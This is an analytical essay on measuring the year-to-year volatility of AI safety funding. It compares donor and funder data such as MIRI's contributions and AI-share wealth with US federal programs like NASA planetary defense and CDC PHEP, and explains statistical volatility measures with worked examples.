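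Even correctly dated income can poorly reflect how much money an organisation has available. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* shows the effect of one exceptional year at MIRI.

| Year | Contributions | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.6m | $7.7m |
| 2021 | $25.8m | $6.8m |
| 2022 | $1.6m | $5.3m |
| 2023 | $1.2m | $6.9m |
| 2024 | $0.6m | $6.5m |

Contributions to MIRI fell by 94% in 2022, but its spending fell by only 22% because it had saved most of the 2021 money. From 2021 to 2024, it received an average of $7.3m a year and spent $6.4m. Contributions are the right series for measuring how much donors' giving varies, though spending is closer to what MIRI's staff experienced.

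A new organisation can itself create a jump in measured funding. METR used to be part of another nonprofit, and its net assets at the end of 2024 equal that year's surplus, so it seems to have started the year with no net assets. Including METR's income in a series from 2024 adds $13.6m at once, although some donors had already supported the same team through gifts recorded in the parent organisation's income.

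Recipients' announcements appear sooner than tax filings, but they mix years in another way. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments that the research nonprofit secured in 2025. The main supporters include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose own lists should already include at least some of the money, so the announcement is more useful for finding gaps in those lists than for adding to the total.

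### Donors' wealth as indirect evidence

When donors don't publish their gifts, their wealth may still be possible to estimate. The link between the two is:

giving = wealth × share of wealth given that year

The second term is usually unknown. The EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* (Macroscopic's former name) put Macroscopic's assets at around $200m in July 2022. Giving $30m in 2025 would be 15% of that. But Macroscopic invested in Anthropic's first two large funding rounds, and Anthropic's value has since risen enormously, so the share may have been much lower.

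Much of the giving expected in the next few years depends on shares in AI companies. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37bn to $100bn a year to what donors intend to give across all causes. The low end of that range is 65 times the amount Manifund lists for AI safety in 2025.

A fall in AI shares could therefore cut AI safety funding, as the 2022 cryptocurrency crash did. One published argument for this uses the example of Nvidia, whose shares lost more than half their value in 2018 and again in 2022. When it was published, Nvidia's implied volatility, the size of yearly price swings implied by option prices, was about 60%. This gave roughly a 15% chance that the share price would fall by more than half in a year. Other shares and cryptocurrency would probably fall at the same time, so donors' capital might halve. Even then, according to the same argument,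 the funding squeeze would be milder than the one in 2023.

The 15% is about right for that level of volatility. In the standard model of share prices, the logarithm of the yearly price change follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 0.60. Halving is a change of −0.69, or 1.16 standard deviations below zero, and the probability of a fall at least that large is about 12%. This assumes the price is as likely to rise as to fall. If instead the average outcome equals today's price, the centre of the curve moves down by 0.18 and the probability is about 20%.

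Donors can keep their giving from falling as far as their shares, so a 15% chance that shares halve doesn't mean a 15% chance that funding halves. Lewars (2026), in *Donors are holding AI wealth at enormous risk*, advises them to diversify and to work out how much they can securely commit over two years. Suppose a donor has $100m, all in one company's shares, and gives away 10% of their current wealth each year. If the share price halves, giving falls from $10m to $5m. If the donor had sold half the shares for cash beforehand, wealth would fall by only 25%, and giving would fall to $7.5m. A donor who had set aside $20m for the next two years could still give $10m in each of them, and would have to cut giving only if the price hadn't recovered by the third year.

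Some smoothing also happens without planning. As Lewars points out, staff at AI companies may have to wait out lock-up periods or follow preset schedules for selling their shares, so money for donations reaches them gradually. The share price on any one day then matters less than the average price while they are selling.

But many donors don't seem to be diversifying. When Anthropic's staff had a chance to sell shares in April 2026, they kept so many that buyers couldn't get as many as they wanted. The company later reached a valuation of $965bn, so waiting paid off, but it left these potential donors exposed to a single share price. Lewars also warns that other large funders hold the same kind of asset. A fall in value would hit them together, so one donor's cuts would be less likely to be offset by another's increase.

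AI hardware and semiconductor shares lost more than $1trn in value in July 2026, and Coefficient committed $352m to AI work in August. Its staff had probably been preparing those grants for months, and its main donors' fortune comes from Facebook, not from chips, so this is weak evidence of how a longer fall across all technology shares would affect giving. Share prices can help identify which years to check for cuts in private giving, but using them to fill in missing years would give the funding series the volatility of the shares.

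## Federal budget records for comparison

US federal programs publish much fuller accounts than AI safety funders do, but their figures still need cleaning before anyone compares the two. Congress adds emergency money, agencies move money after Congress has voted on it, and programs change names. Each can create a false jump in the yearly figures or hide a real one.

### Choosing the programs

Three US programs are good comparisons because they try to prevent or limit rare disasters, as AI safety work does, and have budgets of roughly similar size. NASA's planetary defense program looks for asteroids that could hit Earth and tests ways to deflect them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's (CDC) Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) program gives grants to state and local health departments. The Defense Department's Cooperative Threat Reduction program helps other countries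 secure or destroy nuclear, chemical and biological weapons materials. Their recent budgets run from about $300m to $735m a year, compared with the $566m that Manifund lists for AI safety in 2025.

The three programs also spend money differently. Planetary defense pays for a few expensive spacecraft, PHEP supports many health departments every year, and threat reduction pays largely for contracts abroad. If AI safety funding is more volatile than all three, the result probably doesn't depend on the choice of program. PHEP seems a better comparison than BARDA, the federal agency that pays companies to develop vaccines and treatments, because PHEP's grants, like many philanthropic grants, fund recipients' ongoing work.

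These three programs will make federal funding look somewhat steadier than would a sample chosen before anyone knew which programs would last. All three have existed for more than twenty years, so the comparison leaves out programs that Congress closed, while the AI safety series includes funders that disappeared, such as the FTX Future Fund.

Threat reduction should be the easiest of the three to follow, because it has its own appropriations account. The White House budget office's public database lists budget authority by account back to 1976. Planetary defense and PHEP are lines inside larger accounts, so the database doesn't list them separately. Threat reduction has mostly received around $350m a year over the past decade, but calculating growth rates requires the exact amount for each year from the database. The Energy Department's counterpart, Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation, is larger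 but harder to use, because part of the rise in its total came from absorbing counterterrorism programs from the nuclear weapons account in fiscal 2016.

### Planetary defense since 2008

*How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) provides the longest series. Dreier is the space policy chief of The Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from NASA's budget documents. The table separates the main spacecraft project from the rest of the planetary defense program. Until 2019 that project was DART, which hit an asteroid in 2022 to change its orbit. In the later years it is NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding asteroids.

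| Fiscal year | Whole program | Main spacecraft project | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $3.3m | – | $3.3m |
| 2009 | $3.7m | – | $3.7m |
| 2010 | $5.8m | – | $5.8m |
| 2011 | $7.8m | – | $7.8m |
| 2012 | $20.4m | – | $20.4m |
| 2013 | $20.5m | – | $20.5m |
| 2014 | $40.5m | – | $40.5m |
| 2015 | $40.0m | – | $40.0m |
| 2016 | $50.0m | $6.4m | $43.6m |
| 2017 | $60.0m | $16.1m | $43.9m |
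| 2018 | $76.0m | $41.0m | $35.0m |
| 2019 | $157.0m | $98.0m | $59.0m |
| 2023 | $135.5m | $90.0m | $45.5m |
| 2024 | $296.7m | $255.7m | $41.0m |

The table leaves out 2020, for which Dreier's article has only a proposal from the House of Representatives, and 2021 and 2022, for which it has only projections. The Planetary Society's *Historical NASA Budget Dataset* should fill the gap, since it has a sheet for each year since 2008 with the amounts requested, appropriated and finally obligated for each program. Until those years are added, the program's 14% fall between 2019 and 2023 should not be treated as a one-year change, because its budget may have risen or fallen a lot in between.

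Until 2018, NASA called the program near-Earth object (NEO) observations and kept it inside a research account. It then became "Planetary Defense", with its own budget line. A search for only the new name would produce a series starting in 2018. Tracking only NEO observations would show a 20% fall that year, from $43.9m to $35.0m, although the whole program grew by 27%.

Using requests in place of final amounts would also put a jump in funding in the wrong year. For 2011 the White House requested $20.8m, more than five times its previous request, but the program received $7.8m that year and $20.4m in 2012. A series of requests would therefore show no growth in 2012, when funding more than doubled.

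Even the final amount for a year can differ between budget documents. NASA's June 2024 spending plan (NASA, 2024) lists $250.7m for planetary defense. By September, NASA had added $46m for NEO Surveyor, according to its *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025). Growth in planetary defense funding from 2023 to 2024 is 85% with the June figure and 119% with the extra $46m.

Ideally, every year's figure would come from the last version, but the 2023 figure comes from NASA (2023), a plan published in March, halfway through the fiscal year. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew by More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2023) puts the 2023 total at $137.8m, which would lower the growth rate only from 119% to 115%.

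Congress gave NEO Surveyor $300.0m for 2026, compared with a request of $266.3m, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. That is a minimum for the whole program, which would total about $338m if Congress also granted the $38.0m NASA requested for the rest. A committee bill for 2027 includes $283.7m for NEO Surveyor, according to a summary by the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026), but that figure should stay out of the series because a committee bill isn't an appropriation.

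Projections should stay out as well. In 2019 NASA expected planetary defense to receive $100m in 2024, about a third of what it got, because the projection didn't yet include the NEO Surveyor telescope. In its 2026 request, NASA projected $346.3m for 2027 and $81.0m for 2028, a fall of 77%, because NEO Surveyor is due to launch by June 2028. NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) warns of the same drop unless NASA starts another mission. If it happens, it will be one of the largest swings in the series, even though NASA projected it years in advance.

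### Health grants and pandemic money

PHEP's regular budget grew by 2.8% in fiscal 2023 and then did not change for three years. It rose from $715m in 2022 to $735m in 2023, according to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Cooperative Agreement* (2023), a fact sheet from Trust for America's Health, a public-health advocacy group. The group's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2025) lists $735m for 2024, and its 2026 document of the same title lists that amount for 2025 and 2026. For a ten-year series, a compiler has to add the amounts for 2017 to 2021 from each year's appropriations documents.

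The program's budget was $919m in 2003 (Trust for America's Health, 2022) and had fallen 26% by around 2020 (Trust for America's Health, 2020). That puts its regular budget at about $680m when the COVID-19 pandemic began.

Emergency laws then gave health departments far more. In March 2020 the Coronavirus Preparedness and Response Supplemental Appropriations Act reserved at least $950m for grants to states, localities and similar bodies, and the CARES Act reserved at least another $1.5bn. These grants paid for preparedness and response work that overlapped heavily with PHEP's.

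| | Fiscal 2020 | Fiscal 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular PHEP money only | About $680m | $715m | +5% |
| With the two laws of March 2020 | About $3,130m | $715m | −77% |

The second row leaves out the much larger sums that later laws gave states for testing and vaccination. Including them would require deciding where preparedness ends and the pandemic response begins. Even without them, the $2.45bn makes one of the steadiest federal programs one of the most volatile.

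Whether to include emergency money depends on the question. Regular appropriations better measure how steadily Congress supports a program, while the total including supplementals is closer to what health departments received. The AI safety series needs the same treatment. Its closest equivalent to a pandemic supplemental is the $665m cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute in 2021. Including that donation while excluding the pandemic money would exaggerate the relative volatility of AI safety funding, and the reverse would understate it. The simplest solution is to calculate both series twice, once with all exceptional sums and once without them.

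Supplemental funding can also enter a series unnoticed. In 2008 the CDC awarded PHEP recipients $24m left over from earlier emergency funding for pandemic influenza, according to CDC's *PHEP Timeline*. This money would appear in a total of payments for 2008 but not in a total of regular appropriations for any year. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP)*, a page from the White House budget office, lists obligations for 2023 to 2025, so its figures may differ from the appropriations for similar reasons.

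PHEP can also be confused with the Hospital Preparedness Program. The government used to offer both programs' grants in one announcement but now announces them separately. Anyone compiling the data who used the combined total for the early years and the PHEP total for the later ones would record a cut that never happened.

The CDC also has a reserve fund for responding quickly to infectious diseases. The Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* lists the fund's appropriations separately. If the CDC uses the reserve for grants to health departments, adding the appropriation and the grants together counts the same money twice, as it would for a philanthropy that gives through another fund.

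### One law that covers several years

A one-off law can distort an agency's annual total even without an emergency. In 2025 Congress passed a budget law that gave NASA almost $10bn, mainly for human spaceflight, on top of its regular appropriation. All of it legally counts as a fiscal 2025 appropriation, but the law directs NASA to use parts of it in later years. Congressional Research Service (2026) assigns $575m of this money to 2025, $4.01bn to 2026 and the remaining $5.41bn to later years.

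| NASA's total | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular appropriations only | $24.88bn | $24.84bn | $24.44bn |
| All the extra money in 2025 | $24.88bn | $34.83bn | $24.44bn |
| Extra money in its assigned years | $24.88bn | $25.41bn | $28.45bn |

Regular appropriations fell by 0.2% and then 1.6%. Counting all the extra money in 2025 produces a 40% rise and then a 30% fall, while assigning it to later years produces rises of 2% and 12%. Grants raise the same choice, since they can be counted in full on the award date or spread over several years. An AI safety series that counts Epoch AI's three-year grant entirely in 2026 should be compared with the federal series in the second row, and one that spreads the grant should be compared with the third.

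Agency budget documents don't always include emergency or disaster funding. An older edition of the Congressional Research Service's *NASA Appropriations and Authorizations* adds $109m of emergency funding from a 2017 law and $81m from a 2018 disaster law. Neither amount appears in the NASA budget justifications it used for those years. Each is less than 1% of NASA's budget, but omitting that much would matter a great deal for a program as small as planetary defense.

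### Stopgaps, transfers and unspent money

Stopgap laws usually set amounts for whole accounts, not for the programs inside them. The full-year stopgap for fiscal 2025 gave NASA's science account $7,334m but set no amount for planetary defense, which NASA's table marks with a dash. The planetary defense amount for that year comes from NASA's spending plan, so it partly reflects a decision by NASA rather than Congress.

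Leaving the 2025 figure blank until someone enters the amount from the spending plan is safer than repeating the 2024 figure, which assumes zero growth and lowers the measured volatility. Dreier (2026), writing about NASA's research lines, notes that amounts for the two years should in theory be similar, since the stopgap kept funding flat. But NASA did move some money that year, and planetary science as a whole fell by 1.3%, from $2,764m to $2,728m.

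A compiler can use public records to check for transfers between accounts. OpenOMB, a website that publishes the budget office's instructions to agencies, has a record of $70m moving under NASA's 2025 plan, $68m from space technology and $2m from science. In the Congressional Research Service's figures, those two accounts fall by exactly these amounts between the enacted and the final version, while the exploration account rises by $70m and NASA's total doesn't change. A series based only on the appropriations act would not show that space technology received 6% less than Congress had enacted.

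Agencies sometimes don't spend what Congress provides. Congress enacted $142m for NASA's NEO Surveyor telescope in 2022, but NASA didn't let the project use most of it, according to the Alliance for Space Development, an advocacy group. For 2023, the project's plan called for $170m, the President requested $39.9m, and the project received $90.0m in that year's spending plan. The enacted amount therefore fell by more than a third from 2022 to 2023, even though the money the project could use probably rose.

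In a more recent, agency-wide dispute, a staff report by House Science Committee Democrats (2026) accuses NASA of following the President's proposed 2026 cuts during 2025 instead of the budget Congress had passed. NASA's leaders denied it. If the accusation is right, enacted amounts for 2025 overstate what some programs had available.

Handling these cases requires two federal series. The first contains enacted amounts and subtracts any later cancellation by Congress from the year that originally received the money. The second contains obligations, which also reflect transfers and money that an agency held back. The enacted series measures how much Congress's decisions vary, while obligations are more comparable to a philanthropy's approved grants.

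### Adjusting for inflation

To express every year in the same prices, a compiler multiplies each amount by a ratio of price indexes:

real amount = recorded amount × (price index in the base year ÷ price index in that year)

Adjusting for inflation matters most over long periods. PHEP's funding has fallen 26% since 2003, or 48% after inflation, which implies that prices rose by about 42% over the period. Budgets that look flat before inflation, such as PHEP's since 2023, are also falling slowly after it.

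To adjust for inflation, the Congressional Research Service uses the price index for the whole economy, while The Planetary Society uses one that NASA designed for aerospace projects. The general index is the better choice here because it can also adjust grants to AI safety researchers, who don't have aerospace costs.

### Why a program moves more than its agency

Funding for a single program usually varies much more from year to year than its agency's total budget. From 2023 to 2024, funding for planetary defense more than doubled, while every larger budget total that included it fell.

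| Budget | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO Surveyor | $90.0m | $255.7m | +184% |
| Planetary defense | $135.5m | $296.7m | +119% |
| Planetary science | $3,217m | $2,764m | −14% |
| All NASA science | $7,792m | $7,325m | −6% |
| NASA | $25,384m | $24,877m | −2% |

The same thing happened in 2019, when planetary defense grew by 107%, planetary science by 24% and all NASA science by 11%, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *NASA Appropriations and Authorizations* (2024).

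Agency totals vary less than individual programs partly because of arithmetic. A total's growth is the average growth of its parts, weighted by their size. Planetary defense was about 0.5% of NASA's budget in 2023, so its extra $161m in 2024 could by itself raise the agency's total by only 0.6%. Independent changes also partly cancel out. If 25 programs of equal size each swing by 20% independently, the total swings by about 4%.

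Budget limits make the total even steadier, because one program's gain often comes from another's loss. A later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *NASA Appropriations and Authorizations* lists an earlier version of the 2024 figures, with $2,717m for planetary science and $2,195m for Earth science. In the final version, planetary science is $47m higher, almost exactly the amount NASA added to NEO Surveyor, and Earth science is $56m lower. The total for all science changed by only $9m.

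The AI safety series and the federal series therefore have to be at the same level. Setting a single AI funder beside NASA's whole budget would make philanthropy look unstable partly because NASA adds up hundreds of activities. Reasonable pairs would be:

| AI safety | Federal government |
|---|---|
| One large grant, such as Epoch AI's | One project, such as NEO Surveyor |
| One funder's AI safety giving | One program, such as planetary defense |
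| The whole field | Several catastrophic-risk programs added together |

Combining even two programs can show quite a different change in funding from either program alone. Planetary defense and PHEP together received $871m in 2023 and $1,032m in 2024, a rise of 19%, although planetary defense funding grew by 119% and PHEP funding stayed flat. Adding threat reduction, at a steady $350m or so, would lower the rise to about 13%.

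Comparison programs need to match AI safety funding in the number of separate funding decisions as well as in dollar amount, because a total is steadier when more separate decisions contribute to it. Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the AI safety funding that Manifund lists for 2025, so the field's total behaves more like a single funder's budget than one would expect from the number of funders. The federal programs aren't fully independent of one another either, since the same Congress votes on all of them.

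### Gaps in recent federal records

Federal records have become less complete for individual programs. NASA's 2027 budget request omits the amount each program received in the last completed year, which earlier requests included. Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, calls this a historic departure and considers 2024 the last year with reliable detailed amounts.

NASA published its 2025 spending plan on March 18, 2026, more than five months after that fiscal year ended. According to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026), NASA had no plan for 2026 by April 20, and comparisons with earlier funding were "unknown at the subaccount level". For these years, federal program data took at least as long to appear as Coefficient Giving's grant listings, which are usually published within a few months.

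The 2027 request also drops rows. Dreier compared it with the previous year's request and counted 53 science missions that had probably lost their funding, most of them identifiable only by their missing lines. Some may have moved into larger lines, and NASA hadn't answered requests to confirm the list. A compiler shouldn't enter a zero for a missing row without other evidence, particularly in a request, which Congress may reject. NEO Surveyor still has its own line, so planetary defense is less exposed to this problem than most of NASA's science.

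### Government AI safety bodies

Budgets for government bodies that work on AI safety belong in the AI safety series, not the federal comparison, but they need the same cleaning. In the US, the main such body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency that sets measurement standards.

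Congress provided up to $10m for NIST's AI Safety Institute in fiscal 2024. The administration requested around $50m for 2025, but Congress passed a full-year stopgap that set no separate amount for the institute. Using the request as the 2025 figure would show a fivefold increase that Congress never approved. The 2024 figure is also inexact, because $10m was a ceiling and NIST could spend less.

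NIST's total budget can't substitute for the center's missing spending figures. The agency received $1.85bn for 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service, so doubling a $10m center's budget would raise the total by only about 0.5%. Measuring changes in the center's funding requires data on its own obligations, plus any staff or computing that other parts of NIST pay for.

The UK's AI Security Institute began in April 2023 as a taskforce with £100m of initial funding, meant to last more than one year. If it spent £50m a year for four years and the initial sum covered the first two, recording the £100m in the year the government announced it would give a series of £100m, £0, £50m and £50m. Spreading the £100m over the two years it covered would give £50m every year. The first series shows funding falling to zero and recovering, even though spending stayed constant.

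The institute has also changed its name three times, from Foundation Model Taskforce to Frontier AI Taskforce, then AI Safety Institute, then AI Security Institute. Searching only for the current name would make it look like a new funder in 2025. Growth rates for its budget should be calculated in pounds, since converting each year into dollars first would add exchange-rate swings. Trace already includes the institute's grants to outside researchers, so anyone who adds its whole budget to Trace's total has to subtract them.

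## How to compute a comparable volatility figure

Two people with the same clean budget records can disagree about which program is more volatile if they use different formulas. The table below applies five common measures to three invented programs, each with five years of funding. The first program's funding doubles every year, from $10m to $160m. The second's alternates between $100m and $160m, starting and ending at $100m. The third receives $100m in each of the first two years and $200m in each of the last three.

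| Measure | Doubles every year | Alternates | Steps up once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of log growth rates | 0 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Standard deviation of symmetric growth rates | 0 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Detrended volatility | 0 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Largest drop from a peak | 0% | 37.5% | 0% |

The coefficient of variation makes the doubling program look almost four times as volatile as the alternating one. The other four measures are zero for the doubling program.

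### Log growth rates

For a field that is growing, the most useful measure is usually the standard deviation of its log growth rates. It is roughly the distance between a typical year's growth and the average year's growth:

log growth rate = ln(this year's amount ÷ last year's amount)

volatility = √[sum of (growth rate − average growth rate)² ÷ (n − 1)]

Here n is the number of growth rates, which is one less than the number of years. The alternating program's growth rates are +0.47, −0.47, +0.47 and −0.47, which average zero. Their squares add up to 0.88. Dividing by n − 1, which is 3, gives 0.29, and the square root of that is the volatility, 0.54. A year one standard deviation above average leaves funding 72% higher than average growth would have, and a year one standard deviation below leaves it 42% lower. The doubling program's growth rate is 0.69 every year, so its volatility is zero.

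Percentage changes are less suitable because they treat rises and falls differently. The alternating program rises 60% and then falls 37.5%, so its average change is +11% a year even though it ends where it began. Its logarithmic changes cancel out and average zero.

Dividing by n instead of n − 1 would make short records look too steady. The standard deviation would be 5% too low with ten growth rates and 18% too low with three. Davis, Haltiwanger and colleagues corrected for this in *Volatility and Dispersion in Business Growth Rates* (2007) when they compared US firms with records of different lengths. Comparing a young AI funder with an old federal program also requires dividing by n − 1, because their records differ in length.

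Breaks in the data also affect few growth rates. A change of method makes only the growth rate that spans it unusable, while a missing year removes two. Halving the change over the two-year gap does not recover those two rates, because it averages the two years' growth and hides any swing between them.

### Funds that open or close

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so log growth rates can't be calculated when a fund starts or stops. Replacing the zero with a small number doesn't help, because the answer then depends on the number chosen. For a fund that falls from $32m to nothing, replacing the zero with $1m gives a log growth rate of −3.5, and replacing it with $1,000 gives −10.4.

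The symmetric growth rate avoids this by dividing the change by the average of the two years:

symmetric growth rate = (this year − last year) ÷ [(this year + last year) ÷ 2]

The fund that falls from $32m to zero has a change of −$32m and an average of $16m, so its growth rate is −2, the lowest possible. A fund that goes from zero to any positive amount has a rate of +2, the highest possible. If both years are zero, the rate is undefined and the compiler should leave it blank.

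Davis and Haltiwanger (1990) used this formula in *Gross Job Creation and Destruction* to study employment at 160,000 US manufacturing plants between 1972 and 1986. Plant closures accounted for 25% of the jobs lost each year, and new plants for 20% of the jobs created. A method that couldn't handle zeros would have missed these changes. Plants created jobs at a rate of 9.2% a year and destroyed them at 11.3%, so total employment shrank by only about 2% a year despite far larger changes at individual plants. AI safety funding could likewise have a steady total but large swings for individual recipients.

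Another advantage of the symmetric rate is that a total's growth equals the average growth of its parts, weighted by each part's share of the two-year average. Suppose one fund closes, going from $32m to zero, while another grows from $68m to $100m. Their growth rates are −2 and +0.38, and their weights are 16% and 84%. The weighted average is zero, which is correct because the total was $100m in both years.

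The symmetric and log rates are almost equal for small changes but differ more for large ones, because the symmetric rate can't go above 2. A doubling is 0.67 on the symmetric scale and 0.69 on the log scale, while a tenfold rise is 1.64 and 2.30. Using symmetric rates for AI safety funding and log rates for a federal program would therefore make the comparison unfair. If either series contains a real zero, both need the symmetric rate.

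Leaving out funds that closed also biases the result. Davis and colleagues' basic measure requires ten consecutive growth rates for each firm, and most privately held US firms don't last long enough to have that many. Short-lived firms are more volatile, so Davis and colleagues added a second measure that includes them.

### Spread around an average or a trend

The coefficient of variation uses the yearly amounts themselves instead of their growth:

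coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the yearly amounts ÷ their mean

The doubling program has a mean of $62m and a standard deviation of $61m, so its coefficient of variation is 0.98. This accurately describes the spread of the amounts, but nearly all of that spread comes from growth. The measure works well for a budget with no trend, but if it were used to compare a growing field with a flat federal program, the difference would mostly reflect the field's growth.

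Detrended volatility removes the growth first. The simplest version fits a straight line to the logarithms of the yearly amounts, which is the same as assuming a constant growth rate, and then measures the distances from the line:

detrended volatility = √[sum of (ln of the amount − fitted value)² ÷ (number of years − 2)]

The alternating program has a flat trend line. Its $100m years are 0.19 below the line and its $160m years are 0.28 above it, which gives a detrended volatility of 0.30. The standard deviation of its growth rates is much larger, at 0.54, because each high year produces two large growth rates, one positive and one negative. A detrended figure for one program should therefore never be compared with a growth-rate figure for another.

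*Measuring macroeconomic volatility* (Cariolle, 2012) sorts the measures economists use into three groups: the standard deviation of growth rates, distances from a fitted trend, and distances from a trend found by a statistical filter, which lets the trend bend. Bulíř and Hamann used the Hodrick-Prescott filter in their 2003 study of aid to 72 countries. Their results did not change materially when they changed the filter's setting or used yearly changes instead of a trend.

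Most choices about the trend therefore seem to have little effect on the average size of the swings. *Measuring Macroeconomic Instability* (Cariolle and Goujon, 2015) supports this with export data for 134 countries. Measures of the average swing agreed closely however the trend was calculated, but measures of extreme years, or of whether rises were larger than falls, could differ greatly.

For AI safety funding, the standard deviation of growth rates is a better main measure than detrended volatility, which is useful as a check. The funding records are too short for a flexible trend, which in a five-year series would follow part of any swing and remove that part from the volatility figure. With a straight-line trend, a permanent slowdown in growth would add to the figure as if it were a long swing. Detrending also needs an unbroken series, which is hard to get when the people compiling the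 data keep changing their methods.

Bulíř and Hamann's results also show how much a volatility figure depends on the unit and the type of average. They divided the variance of each country's aid by the variance of its government revenue, so a ratio above one means aid was more volatile.

| Unit | Average ratio | Median ratio | Countries where aid was more volatile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent of GDP | 3.94 | 1.10 | 37 of 72 |
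| US dollars per person | 1.33 | 0.36 | 23 of 72 |

Aid was more volatile than revenue on average, but in dollars per person, revenue was more volatile in two-thirds of the countries. A minority with very high ratios of aid volatility to revenue volatility pulled up the average. Exchange rates explain part of the difference between the units, since governments collect revenue in local currency. They are mostly not a problem when comparing US philanthropy with US agencies, because both use dollars. A comparison of several AI funders with several federal programs should still report the median ratio as well as the average.

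A ratio of variances makes the difference between two programs look larger than a ratio of standard deviations does. If one program's standard deviation is twice another's, its variance is four times as large.

### Falls only

Standard deviations treat an unexpected increase as being as bad as an equal cut. Someone who mainly cares about layoffs needs a separate measure, such as the largest drop from a peak:

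drop from peak = (highest amount so far − this year's amount) ÷ highest amount so far

For each year, the compiler calculates the percentage drop from the highest earlier funding level, then keeps the largest value. A program that receives $100m, $80m, $60m and $90m has a largest drop of 40%, from $100m to $60m. Its worst single-year fall is only 25%, from $80m to $60m, so year-to-year changes alone would understate the decline. The program in the table whose funding steps up once has fairly high growth-rate volatility but no drop.

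This measure doesn't use a trend, so it avoids the disagreement that Cariolle and Goujon found. However, it can only stay the same or rise as a record gets longer, because every extra year is another chance for a deep cut. Both series should therefore cover the same number of years. The measure is also sensitive to one-off gifts. A field that receives $100m, $300m and $100m in successive years shows a 67% drop, even if everyone knew that the extra $200m wouldn't be repeated.

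### Adjusting for size

Small budgets usually swing more than large ones in proportion to their size, much as a single program moves more than its agency.

Plerou, Amaral and colleagues (1999), in *Ivory Tower Universities and Competitive Business Firms*, measured this effect for research spending at 719 US universities from 1979 to 1995. They grouped the universities by size and calculated the standard deviation of log growth rates in each group. It fell as a power of size:

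volatility is proportional to size^(−β), with β = 0.25 ± 0.05

At β = 1/4, a university that spends sixteen times as much as another has half the volatility. Plerou and colleagues found the same exponent in the funding of 90 English and 60 Canadian universities. For business firms and national economies, the exponent was about 1/6, so volatility fell less with size.

If universities were collections of independent schools of equal size, β would be 1/2, and a university sixteen times as large would have a quarter of the volatility. But larger universities mostly have larger schools and only somewhat more of them. In the US data, the number of schools grows as the 0.25 power of university size, and the typical school's size grows as the 0.75 power. Larger schools are also a little steadier, with volatility falling as the 0.16 power of school size. Combining these gives β = 0.25 ÷ 2 + 0.75 ×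 0.16 = 0.245, almost exactly the exponent measured directly. The agreement makes the result more convincing, although both calculations rely on the same universities.

To compare two programs of different sizes, the compiler can rescale one to the size of the other:

adjusted volatility = measured volatility × (program's size ÷ reference size)^β

The median yearly amount is a reasonable choice for a program's size. Suppose a $50m program has a volatility of 0.40 and an $800m program has 0.20. Rescaling the smaller one to $800m gives the following:

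| β | Adjusted volatility of the $50m program |
|---|---|
| 0 (no adjustment) | 0.40 |
| 1/6 | 0.25 |
| 1/4 | 0.20 |
| 1/2 | 0.10 |

As measured, the smaller program is twice as volatile as the larger one. It is slightly more volatile at 1/6, equally volatile at 1/4, and less volatile at 1/2.

It isn't clear which exponent fits funders. Plerou and colleagues studied organisations that receive and spend research money, and a university with many sponsors may get steadier with size in a way that a foundation with one main donor doesn't. Spending is also smoother than awards. The exponent is open to statistical doubt too, because it comes from a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. Fatke (2020), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, warns political scientists that such a plot is a necessary but not sufficient test of a power law. Fatke's subject is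 how often large events occur, which is a different kind of power law, but with both kinds a line can fit well over a limited range of sizes.

Choosing federal programs of similar size is safer than adjusting for size. At β = 1/4, a twofold difference in size changes the expected volatility by only 16%, so even a badly wrong exponent would have little effect. The adjusted figure also shows only whether AI safety funding is volatile for its size, while recipients face the unadjusted swings.

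### Sampling error

With a complete series, we can calculate exactly how much funding varied in the years on record. But people usually want to know how volatile the funding tends to be, and a short record may cover unusually calm or turbulent years.

The standard calculation assumes that the growth rates are independent and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. It uses the chi-square distribution, which describes how the variance of a normal sample scatters around the true variance. For a measured standard deviation s, the 95% interval runs from

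s × √[(n − 1) ÷ upper chi-square value] to s × √[(n − 1) ÷ lower chi-square value]

With ten growth rates, the upper and lower values are 19.02 and 2.70, so the interval runs from 0.69 to 1.83 times the estimate. The table applies the formula to a measured volatility of 0.30.

| Growth rates | Interval as a multiple of the estimate | Interval if the estimate is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.29 | 0.16 to 1.89 |
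| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 0.18 to 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 0.21 to 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 | 0.23 to 0.44 |

Three growth rates are too few to distinguish a fairly steady program from an extremely unstable one, since a short record can easily miss the bad years. The confidence interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because, as *Confidence interval for a normal variance* explains, sample variances don't scatter symmetrically around the true value.

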